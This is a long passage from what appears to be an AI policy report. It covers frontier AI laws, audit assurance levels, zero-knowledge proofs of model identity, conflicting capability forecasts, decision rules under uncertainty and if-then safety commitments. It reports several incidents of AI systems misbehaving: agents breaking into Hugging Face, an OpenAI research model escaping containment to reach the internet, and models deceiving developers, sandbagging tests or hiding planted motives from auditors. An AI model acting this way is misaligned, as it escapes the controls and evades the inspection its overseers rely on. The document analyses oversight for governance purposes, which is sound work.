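| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | State officials receive reports, with no compulsory audit |
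| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | A state office, with no compulsory audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | The independent auditor |
| European Union, AI Act | Since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep models secure | The European Commission, which can test models itself |

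California's law bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. It also requires them to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries matter because a company may use a powerful model internally for months before the public hears of it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

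Like Anthropic's agreement with METR, the law lets a developer redact what it publishes, in this case to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The developer must describe and justify each redaction and keep the full text for five years. A court or investigator can later check whether the redaction was honest, although an ordinary reader can't.

The law defines a critical incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which hurt nobody physically, would have to qualify under another part of the definition. For example, the law covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and reveals a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company could dispute the meaning of most of those terms. In a reply to critics that Mowshowitz reproduces,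 Amodei says Anthropic wanted a stronger bill than the one that passed.

New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The law's shorter reporting deadline is useful in an emergency, but it starts only when the company learns of an incident or has good reason to believe one occurred. OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents were attacking Hugging Face, and a reporting deadline gives a company no direct reason to look harder for incidents.

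Illinois comes closest to requiring the sort of check that METR does by invitation. It was the first state to make annual independent audits compulsory for large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But a yearly audit can miss several models when a company replaces them every few months. If auditors mainly check whether a company follows its own framework, a company with an undemanding framework will pass easily. The first audits are more than a year away, which leaves time to decide what auditors must be able to see and who is competent to do the work.

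The EU's rules give regulators the strongest powers on paper. The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can demand documents, appoint independent experts and get access to a model, including its source code. It can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

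A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can meet these duties, and it generally calls for outside evaluators to test the riskiest models. Enforcement is so new that it is unclear how often the Commission will use its powers, or whether it has enough specialists to do so. The rules apply mainly to models that companies place on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company keeps for its own research elsewhere.

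At the US federal level, outside checks still depend on companies' promises. Anthropic says that the companies behind the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, but they face no penalty for breaking a pledge. As of early December 2026, Congress had not enacted the FRONTIER Act or any rival bill. Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

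A federal law could also weaken the existing checks. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic's leaked draft, a variation on the FRONTIER Act, was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Comparisons of federal bills should therefore weigh what each bill adds against the state duties it would cancel. For example, replacing the Illinois audit requirement with a national one that began in 2029 would lose a year of audits, even if the national wording was stricter.

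### Grading an audit

A company can currently say it was "audited" whether the auditor asked questions for two days or inspected it for three months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four assurance levels to distinguish such checks. The lowest covers an audit of limited length and depth, and the highest involves continuous verification designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

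The difference matters most for records. An auditor who relies on the company's own logs will miss whatever they leave out, as METR missed the January break-in by Claude Opus 4.6. For higher assurance, the auditor would have to collect some records independently, or plant incidents and test whether the company's search finds them.

An audit's grade would measure how thoroughly the auditor examined the model, not how dangerous the model is. A thorough audit of a dangerous model should produce a bad finding with high confidence. Companies will be tempted to advertise the grade as a safety rating, so any scheme needs to publish the grade and the finding together.

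Auditors can also learn more if they see inside the model. Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only submit prompts and read answers will miss too much. With white-box access, auditors can run stronger attacks, examine activations and retrain a copy of the model to check whether an ability that seems absent is only suppressed. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see code, training data and internal test results.

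Builders worry that this would help someone steal the model, but auditors don't need their own copy. The company can let them run approved kinds of analysis on its own computers, or work in a secure room on its premises, with legal penalties for leaks. Such access would have helped after the Hugging Face break-in, when METR couldn't even query the main model involved. Even with this access, an audit would not prove that a model is safe, because the interpretability tools auditors would use still miss most planted motives.

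### Proof of which model produced an answer

The public learns little from even a perfect test if the company tests one model and sells another. This can happen without dishonesty because companies adjust models constantly and may do so after an evaluator has left. Cryptographic methods can detect such a switch without revealing the model.

The company first uses a mathematical function to turn the model's stored numbers into a short fingerprint, which it publishes. Changing a single stored number would almost certainly change the fingerprint, but nobody can work backwards from it to the model. When the model later answers a question, the company can produce a zero-knowledge proof, a certificate showing that a model with that fingerprint gave that answer to that question. Anyone can check the certificate without seeing the stored numbers. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models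 using zkSNARKs* (South et al., 2024) applies this method to whole sets of test questions, so that a company can prove a model's score while keeping the model secret.

The main obstacle is the time needed to produce a proof. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang produced one for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, but a chatbot answers in seconds, and the leading models are much larger. The proof was under 200 kilobytes, so it is easy to send and check.

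Checking a random sample of answers would reduce the computation needed. Suppose a company uses an unapproved model for 1% of its answers. If it has to keep a tamper-proof record of every answer, an inspector can pick 300 at random and demand proof that each came from the approved model. The chance that all 300 did is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspector would catch the substitution about 95% of the time. At 15 minutes each, the proofs would take about three days on one machine. A company that switched models for one answer in a million would almost certainly escape detection, which is a serious gap if it switches only for the most dangerous requests.

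A valid proof also doesn't show whether the model is safe, whether the test was good or whether the model recognised that it was being tested. It covers only models whose fingerprints the company has registered. The break-ins at Hugging Face and in Anthropic's tests came from models running inside a company's own evaluations, where no customer would ask for a certificate. To find an unregistered model, an inspector would have to account for the company's use of computing power, which would require records much like those needed for the check that Anthropic dropped.

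## How to choose when forecasts disagree

Illinois will require its first independent audits of large AI developers in 2028. If AI that can replace the people who build it is 20 years away, auditors have plenty of time to get those audits right. But some forecasters now expect such AI in 2027, in which case the audits will start too late for the models that most need them. A funder could try to choose between these forecasts by checking whose forecasts have been right so far.

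### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that almost everyone had expected too little. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks that someone who expected what these leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

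The table gives some of the forecasts. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
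| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not yet | Not yet |

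Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, but the actual scores were higher still. Forecasters were more accurate about the wider economy, which has changed much less than the test scores.

A large standing panel still expects the biggest changes to take decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026 on when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

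These dates assume that the panel will agree on AGI before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, and doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

The panel's short-term forecasts were soon out of date. Its experts expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

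METR's latest figures show no sign of a slowdown. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. These horizons are for a 50% success rate, and they would be shorter for an 80% rate. The 50% horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

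If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow tenfold in a year, reaching about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes METR's original trend as a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. That trend would give only about 90 hours by the same date. By November 2028, the two trends would give about 2,700 and 290 hours, a more than ninefold difference.

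Models are weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR had models design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Why past misses don't settle the next forecast

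Many of the low forecasts were wrong for the same reason. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so the forecasts for mathematics, programming and time horizons were all too low. These errors are closer to one mistake than to a dozen, so they aren't enough reason to conclude that AI forecasts are always too slow and to bring every date forward.

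Todd had corrected for this by the end of 2025, and his forecasts became more accurate. Anyone who shortens a corrected forecast again, on the assumption that forecasters always underestimate the pace of progress, is counting the same evidence twice.

Some people have instead overestimated how fast AI would progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (August 2025) looked back at arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have raised the 50% time horizon to eight hours by August. Progress was only somewhat faster than before. However, Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 now looks too low.

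*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Todd puts it at 70% to 90%, which still makes the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. The scenario underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

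Forecasters can also correct themselves too soon. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the January forecast much too conservative. But METR's margin of error for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, METR reported 27 hours, which is close to the original forecast, though the comparison is rough because METR had changed the tasks.

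The measurements also have problems. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set and estimated the other times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but a straight line through the whole history treats these two tenfold increases as equal steps.

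The trend's causes may not last either. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, attributes the fast pace to AI developers' rapid expansion of reinforcement learning. It predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of their computing power. METR's figures had not shown that slowdown by November 2026, which counts against the 2026 date, but it could still happen in 2027.

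### One month, two readings

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts a long way in a year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The date moved partly because Kokotajlo, after seeing Opus 4.6, lowered the 80% time horizon he thought such AI would need from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, that revision alone brings the date forward by about six months.

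In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes to earlier forecast dates. It noted that people disagree strongly about whether the time horizon trend will steepen as models improve, which can produce "vastly different predictions" from the same data.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published after METR's study of Anthropic, calculates that the study implied a 1.7-fold speedup from AI. Less than three months earlier, even the forecasters' most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%. Unless builders deliberately slow down, all the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, meaning AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts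 at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

The forecasters deserve credit for reporting such a large miss, but the miss is also a reason for caution about their new dates. Their biggest source was METR's heavily redacted report. Their methods still give dates ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher.

Eleven days later, Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that records of real work supported the opposite conclusion. An extrapolation of METR's trend put the 80% time horizon at 26.7 hours in September. Naam calculates that this was 133 times the horizon for OpenAI's own research work and 177 times that for Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes respectively.

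Some of that gap comes from the extrapolation. In October, Todd thought METR's 80% horizon was on track to reach about 6 hours by the end of the year. But 6 hours is still 30 times as long as 12 minutes, so Naam's main point still holds.

Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that, without human help, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but that they failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. These figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). An agent that succeeds about half the time can't replace researchers, but it can save them a lot of work if they can easily spot its failures. Lifland and colleagues forecast a date for replacement, while Naam measures current reliability, so the two sides are partly describing different things.

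It is also uncertain how fast AI would improve if research were automated early. Cotra writes that if the speedup compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats this as a separate question and made a strong update towards early automation but only a moderate one towards runaway acceleration, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later.

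### What deep uncertainty means for a budget

Under ordinary risk, people agree on the odds even though they don't know the outcome. An insurer can't say which houses will burn down this year but has a good idea of how many. Under deep uncertainty, informed people can't agree on the odds either.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's uncertainty about their own answer accounted for the rest. Weighting the panel's experts equally gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (25% of 80%). The AI Futures forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance of a more demanding milestone before 2028. Some panel members may have changed their minds since METR's report, but those changes are unlikely to have closed so large a gap.

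Averaging the two camps' dates doesn't help much, because the midpoint of 2027 and 2050 is around 2038, which neither camp considers especially likely. A ten-year programme timed to finish in 2038 would be far too late if the earlier date is right and needlessly rushed if the later one is.

### Four plans in three futures

A funder can instead compare how each plan would do in several possible futures. The losses below are invented, on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 100 (catastrophe). "Reliable tools" means interpretability tools that can find most of the dangerous hidden aims in AI systems by the time powerful AI arrives.

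| Plan | AI soon, unreliable tools | AI soon, reliable tools | AI late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly interpretability | 80 | 20 | 15 |
| Mostly rules and inspection | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Mostly resilience | 55 | 50 | 20 |
| A mix of all three | 58 | 32 | 20 |

The usual method is to multiply each loss by its probability and add up the results. Suppose one adviser gives the three futures probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. The interpretability plan's expected loss is then 0.2 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.5 × 15, or 29.5, the lowest of the four plans. A more worried adviser gives 60%, 20% and 20%. The same plan's expected loss rises to 55, the highest of the four, and rules have the lowest, at 44.

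Under deep uncertainty, nobody can say which adviser is right, but a funder can compare the plans on each adviser's figures and look for one that neither would consider a bad mistake. The mix is a good compromise because it is only 1.7 worse than the best plan on the first adviser's figures and 1.2 worse than the best plan on the second's.

The funder can also find out how much the advisers' disagreement matters. Suppose each adviser now gives a probability for the worst future, in which AI comes soon and the tools are unreliable, and divides the rest equally between the other two futures. Interpretability is then best if the worst future's probability is below about 28%, the mix is best between about 28% and 53%, and rules are best above about 53%. Two advisers who say 30% and 50% don't need to settle their disagreement, because both should choose the mix.

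The resilience plan can also be the best choice. For someone who thinks reliable tools can't arrive in time, and who sees a 40% chance that powerful AI arrives soon and a 60% chance that it arrives late, the expected loss is 34 under the resilience plan and 35.2 under the mix.

Other decision rules use no probabilities. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the rule of choosing the plan whose largest possible loss is smallest. Leonard Savage, another statistician, suggested in 1951 that people compare regrets. A plan's regret is how much more it loses than the best plan for the future that occurs. If AI comes soon and the tools are reliable, the mix loses 32 and the interpretability plan loses 20, so the mix has a regret of 12. Minimax regret means choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

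| Plan | Expected loss, first adviser | Expected loss, second adviser | Worst loss | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly interpretability | 29.5 | 55 | 80 | 30 |
| Mostly rules and inspection | 37 | 44 | 50 | 20 |
| Mostly resilience | 36 | 47 | 55 | 30 |
| A mix of all three | 31.2 | 45.2 | 58 | 12 |

The worst-case rule favours the rules plan, so a funder who mainly fears disaster has a reason to choose it. Minimax regret favours the mix, which is a reason to choose the mix if the funder mainly fears having backed the wrong plan. Using a formal method makes clear what people disagree about, though it doesn't remove the disagreement.

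### How each method can mislead

The worst-case rule does not depend on how likely the worst case is. If the future with AI soon and unreliable tools had only a 1% chance, and the other two futures had 49% and 50%, the rule would still lead to choosing the rules plan, even though that plan's expected loss would be about 35, compared with about 18 for the interpretability plan.

The worst-case choice also depends on which futures the analysis includes. Suppose a critic adds one in which a government abuses its new powers over AI, with a loss of 90 under the rules plan and no more than 50 under the others. The choice then switches to resilience, however unlikely the abuse is. The worst-case rule makes most sense when the worst outcome is irreversible and everyone agrees that its probability is more than negligible.

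A stranger fault of minimax regret is that adding a plan nobody would choose can change which of the other plans wins. Suppose someone adds a halt to advanced development, with losses of 30, 75 and 65 in the three futures. The halt isn't the best choice for either adviser or under either of the other decision rules. But it lowers the best available loss in the worst future from 50 to 30, so every other plan's regret there rises by 20. The mix's largest regret rises from 12 to 28, while the rules plan's stays at 20, so the rules plan now wins.

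This is partly defensible, because if a halt could reduce the loss to 30, a funder who chose the mix would be giving up more than before and might reasonably mind. But whoever draws up the list of plans can steer the result by adding an option, perhaps one that no government would adopt. A careful analyst would therefore publish the ranking with and without each option.

The mix looks good in all these comparisons partly because of the numbers chosen for it. If each of the three specialised plans got a third of the budget, and a third of the money had a third of the effect, the mix would lose about 62, 37 and 22. The table lists losses of 58, 32 and 20 because it assumes that the parts strengthen one another, which is plausible for safeguards that fail in different cases. Without that assumption, the mix still has the smallest maximum regret, at about 17, but the second adviser would rank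 it behind both rules and resilience.

Minimum scale is a more serious problem. An inspectorate with three employees may be unable to examine one large builder properly, so a third of the money could buy much less than a third of the inspection. If splitting the budget raised the mix's losses to 70, 45 and 28, both advisers would rank the mix last. Its largest regret would be 25, and rules would have the smallest maximum regret, at 20. A single charity should therefore ask what other funders already support, because it can specialise and still contribute to a balanced portfolio across the field.

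### Looking for the conditions in which a plan fails

Robust decision making is a way of improving plans as well as ranking them. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set it out in a 2003 book. In a 2006 summary, *Despite Deep Scientific Uncertainty, Long-Term Problems Can Be Tackled*, they propose asking which actions today can best bring about a desirable future, since better tools can't make the future predictable.

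*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to test a plan against many possible futures, whereas the usual practice is to plan for a single best-estimate future. Analysts run a computer model of the problem under many combinations of assumptions, "thousands to millions of times" according to Lempert's slides, and record where the proposed plan fails. They then look for what the failures have in common, change the plan to deal with it and run the test again. The slides apply this method to a regional transport plan for Sacramento, which had to improve travel while meeting strict limits on greenhouse gases.

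This can be done by hand for the invented example. Suppose that AI comes soon, that a loss above 50 counts as failure, and that nobody knows what share of dangerous hidden aims the interpretability tools will find. Suppose also that each plan's loss falls in a straight line from its "unreliable tools" figure, when the tools find none of these aims, to its "reliable tools" figure, when they find all of them. The mix's loss is 58 minus 26 times the share found, so it fails if the tools find less than about 31%. The interpretability plan fails if they find less than half, and the resilience plan fails unless they find everything. The rules plan never fails, because its loss is never more than 50.

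This is more useful than an overall score because people can investigate the 31%. In Anthropic's auditing game, auditors without the training data found the planted motive at most 15% of the time. At 15%, the mix would lose about 54 and the interpretability plan 71. A funder who wanted the mix would have reason to put more of its money into inspection until the tools improved. The figure could also serve as a trigger for changing the plan.

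Robust decision making still requires funders to judge what counts as failure. If failure means doing more than 15 points worse than the best plan, the mix never fails in this example, whether AI comes soon or late. The rules plan fails if AI comes soon and the tools find more than 90% of hidden aims, because it underfunds something that would have worked. When every plan fails somewhere, a funder has to consider how likely each failure is and decide which to risk. But the method lets people argue about one specific condition, such as whether the tools will find a third of hidden aims by 2028, instead of the odds of the whole future.

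A computer model can only explore the assumptions its makers put into it. If they leave out the possibility that an AI system could deceive its inspectors, even a million runs won't show that the rules plan depends on inspectors not being deceived. People who disagree with the plan are the most likely to notice such a gap, which is one reason to value the version of the method in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), where Lempert stresses deliberation among experts, decision-makers and the public.

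### Uses in AI policy

So far, people have mostly proposed these methods for AI rather than applied them. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a LessWrong post, recommends generating thousands of scenarios and designing policies robust and adaptable enough to do well in almost all of them. It argues that preparing for only the one to three most likely futures is often futile. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) draws on the same literature, including a study that used robust decision making to assess British state support for nuclear power. The comparison is useful because a government has to commit to a nuclear plant long before it knows what electricity will cost.

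*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) applies the idea to designing regulation. It proposes that policymakers should have the capacity and resources to act early and at scale, should respond quickly to changing conditions, and should set risk thresholds suited to complex systems.

Forecasters already have some of the tools for a fuller test of spending plans. The AI Futures Project's computer model simulates many possible paths for AI progress. In November the team discarded the paths that didn't match METR's estimate, to improve its forecast date. An analyst who wants a robust plan could keep a wider range of paths and check how each plan performs on every one. Estimating the losses would be the hard part, because nobody has good data on how much harm an extra $100 million of audits or backups would prevent.

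### What has to start early

Even when people disagree about how large the losses would be, a funder can compare how long each investment takes to become useful with how much warning people will get. If people could recognise dangerous AI six months before it arrived, the funder could wait for that warning before starting a three-month project, but would have to start a three-year project earlier, without knowing whether it would be needed.

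These lead times are rough, and some are guesses:

| Investment | Lead time | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switching on an existing monitor | Days | OpenAI says it already has one that would have caught the Hugging Face attack |
| Placing outside evaluators inside a builder | Weeks to months | The builder has to agree, and the evaluators need vetting and secure equipment |
| Fixing a known flaw in widely used software | Months | The PHP fix took 71 days from report to release, and many servers still lack it |
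| Compulsory audits | One to three years | Illinois signed its law in July 2026, and audits start in 2028 |
| Replacing outdated computer systems in essential services | Several years | Owners have to buy, test and switch over without stopping the service |
| An interpretability tool that could clear a model for release | Perhaps five to ten years | Amodei's forecast in April 2025 |

There is little point in delaying quick, cheap measures. They are the only ones that can be ready in time if the AI Futures forecasters are right, and they cost little if those forecasters are wrong. The best measures to delay are expensive ones with short lead times, such as taking services offline or interrupting a training run, as long as somebody is watching for warning signs and has the authority to act.

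Suppose a four-year research programme could start in January 2027 or January 2029, and so finish at the beginning of 2031 or 2033. If its results are useful only at the end, the two-year delay matters only if powerful AI arrives between those finish dates. The delay makes no difference to someone certain that powerful AI will arrive in 2027, when the programme would be too late regardless, or in 2050, when it would be finished regardless. For someone who gives a 15% chance to arrival in 2031 or 2032, waiting lowers the programme's chance of helping by 15 percentage points.

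So a long project can be most urgent for a funder who is undecided between the forecasts. Interpretability research produces useful tools along the way, which adds to the case for starting now. It also trains researchers, who can move to monitoring or investigations if time runs short.

AI could shorten lead times for research. If it doubled the pace, a tool that people would need eight years to build might take four. AI could help less with passing a law, hiring officials or persuading hospitals to practise with paper charts, because much of the time these take goes on negotiation and training. This is a reason to start on laws and institutions first and to expect some of the research to catch up later.

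However, AI may be slow to help with safety research in particular. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and someone has to judge whether an interpretability tool's output is accurate when there are no known correct answers to check it against. A funder who postponed safety research in the hope that AI would soon do it would be relying on AI for the kind of work at which it has improved least.

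Most of these investments need skilled people, who take years to train. A government could start hiring and training inspectors now, before it decides whether to require audits, licences or a halt. The inspectors could examine dangerous models if powerful AI came soon, and would have time to practise on less dangerous ones if it came late.

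## Thresholds, pauses and delays

Hiring inspectors early is sensible on almost any forecast, but interrupting a training run is too expensive to do without a specific reason. People who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can still agree in advance on what would count as a reason. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) argues for such agreements. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to put certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready.

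Karnofsky pointed out that people can adopt such commitments without agreeing on whether major risks are imminent. People who expect a capability in 2050 give up little by promising to respond to it, while those who expect it in 2027 get a promise they think will soon apply. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, also credits METR, the researcher Paul Christiano and the British government with developing the idea. By September 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed versions, and 16 companies had said they would write similar ones. That December, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed six capabilities that might deserve this kind of preparation.

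### What a commitment has to contain

Opacity weakens the four things an if-then commitment needs: a measurable sign, a margin for measurement error, a prepared response, and someone who can make the developer carry out that response.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability. The company doesn't release a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the Critical level, the company also needs safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. In hacking, a Critical model could attack well-defended systems by itself, without instructions on how to do it. Testers can at least try to measure that ability, but they have no comparable test for a hidden aim. Commitments therefore work better for a model's capabilities than for its inclinations, because it is hard to define the condition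 that would trigger a commitment about inclinations.

The margin between the score that triggers action and the score at which a model becomes dangerous has to cover the test's inaccuracy, the gains a model could make between tests, and the time needed to introduce safeguards. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 100. If the test can understate a model's ability by 15 points, the developer has to act at 85. If scores rise by 5 points a month and the developer tests every two months, a model could gain 10 points between tests, which lowers the trigger to 75. If the safeguards then take a month to put in place, the trigger falls to 70.

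Nobody knows whether 15 points is the right allowance for an opaque model. The model may recognise the test and deliberately underperform, and its capabilities may change suddenly with scale, a possibility that Anthropic's August risk report lists among its limitations. A threshold can also be so hard to measure that a company crosses it without knowing. METR thought Anthropic might have done this with its early-warning threshold for automated research.

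OpenAI responded to this uncertainty in August 2026 by changing the burden of proof. According to a news report that the Office of Rep. Lieu republished, the company said of an unreleased model called Astra that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". Acting on this basis is much safer than waiting for proof of danger. But the worse the tests are, the less often a developer can rule out danger, so a company that applied the rule honestly to opaque models would have to stop often.

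The response has to work when somebody needs it. On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access from a training environment that was supposed to prevent it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI has since built a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

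Preparing to stop a run is easier than preparing to resume it safely. To resume safely, the developer has to correct whatever went wrong in the model, and it can't be sure it has done so without a way to read the model's aims.

Under OpenAI's framework, a group of the company's leaders recommends safeguards, its leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. All of them are responsible for a company that would lose money by pausing. An outsider who wanted to hold OpenAI to its framework would need evidence that is mostly inside the company. Evaluators placed inside a company could see more of that evidence, but they can't impose penalties, as Karpf notes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026).

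*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, suggests testing whether people are quietly moving their thresholds by asking what commitment someone would have written in 2020. One likely answer is that companies should pause if AI shows what looks like deception or misalignment. Models have since done this, and nobody knows which safeguards would be enough, so the post concludes that companies should pause.

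The post is right that a threshold tends to look less alarming once a model has crossed it. But people can also learn that they chose a threshold badly. After models first showed deception in a contrived test, years of widespread use followed without a catastrophe, so a pause at that point might have been too early to help much. A developer can show that it is revising a threshold in good faith by publishing its reasons well before any model reaches it. OpenAI has not done this. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its framework in August, just as its models were approaching or reaching the Critical level.

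### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company had committed to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Anthropic argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing, as quoted in a commentary on Amodei's September essay. If the new front-runner is less careful, the pause could increase the danger. This is a serious argument, but it applied just as well in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise.

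Anthropic's version history shows four further revisions, from 3.1 to 3.4, the last taking effect on 8 July. The August risk report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Early thresholds were partly guesses, and a company should correct bad ones, but outsiders can hardly hold it to a document that it revises every month or two.

Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals with target dates. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal set in February, to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that is at least as good as all the participants in the company's public bug bounty combined. Anthropic had only moderate confidence of succeeding by 1 January 2027, but finished on 6 October. The work is useful, and dated goals are easier to check than vague intentions. But Anthropic itself judges whether it has met them,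 and missing one doesn't oblige it to stop anything.

Nathan Calvin's complaints included the lost commitments and a second document, the "frontier compliance framework", which he called weaker. The framework has no binding provisions on models that the company uses internally. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended both changes by saying that the company needed flexibility.

Amodei gives a broader defence in his November essay. He argues that good safety practices spread because job candidates and customers start to demand them from other companies, and that this works best when the company with those practices is in the lead. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. That promise is much weaker than an if-then commitment, because it has no trigger outsiders could measure and leaves the judgement to the company.

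### The slowdowns of 2026

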